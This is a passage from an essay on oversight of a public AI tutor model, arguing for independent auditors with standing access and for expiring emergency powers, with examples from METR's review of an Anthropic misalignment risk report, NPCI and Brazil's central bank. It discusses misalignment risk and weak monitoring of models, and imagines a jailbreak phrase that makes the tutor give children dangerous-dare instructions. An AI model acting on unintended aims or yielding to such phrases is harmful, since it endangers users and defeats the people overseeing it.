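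An operator that publishes its rules and test scores can still choose what outsiders see. METR's October 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report shows how much that can matter. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, which roughly means acting on aims their developers didn't intend. METR thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

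METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader with only the public report could have reached the same overall conclusion as METR while trusting the monitoring too much. That mistake would become dangerous as the models improved, because their abilities would no longer be limited enough to make up for weak monitoring.

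India has had a similar experience with NPCI. A government security audit completed in 2019 found more than 40 weaknesses in NPCI's systems, some critical, including card numbers stored without encryption. NPCI said it had dealt with the findings. The public learned of the audit only because Reuters obtained it and reported on it in 2020. The audit may well have made payments safer, but it didn't help people outside the government judge how well NPCI was doing its job.

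The auditor of a public model should have standing access to the operator's records, like the access Brazil's audit court has to some BCB systems. It should be able to read failed tests, incident reports, training data and any minister's request to change the model. The legislature should choose and pay the auditor. The operator shouldn't have the veto that Anthropic held over METR's review. Some material has to stay private, such as children's conversations and methods for defeating the safeguards. The tribunal could decide disputes about what to remove, and the auditor should always be free to publish whether the removed material changed its conclusion.

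### Urgent changes

All of this takes time, and some faults need fixing sooner. Suppose pupils discover a phrase that makes the tutor give instructions for a dangerous dare, and one in 5,000 conversations now contains it. With 200,000 conversations a week, if the operator had to wait for the board through a 30-day consultation, about 170 children would receive the instructions in that time, and some could be hurt.

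The usual answer is an emergency power that expires. The operator could block the dangerous answers immediately, or return to an earlier version of the model, without asking anyone. It would have to tell the board, the testers and the auditor within 24 hours. The change would lapse after 14 days unless the board voted to keep it. The board could delay publishing the details until the phrase no longer worked, so that more children didn't learn it from the notice.

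Brazil's experience shows why the expiry date matters. The BCB suspended WhatsApp payments for about nine months starting in 2020, and Pix launched during that time. According to Musat, WhatsApp alleged that the BCB was worried about a competitor. The BCB may have needed all nine months, but it never had to convince anyone else that it did. An expiry date would also have forced an early review of the 2025 ban on editing random Pix keys, which made shops' printed QR codes useless for months.

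A minister could still abuse the emergency power by calling the history of the jailed journalists a danger to public order. The power should therefore cover only a short list of physical and sexual dangers and security faults, and the operator shouldn't be able to use it twice for the same problem. It should let the operator block an answer but not write a new one. If the board hasn't voted by the fourteenth day, the servers should automatically restore the previous rule, so that nobody can make an emergency change permanent by delaying the vote.
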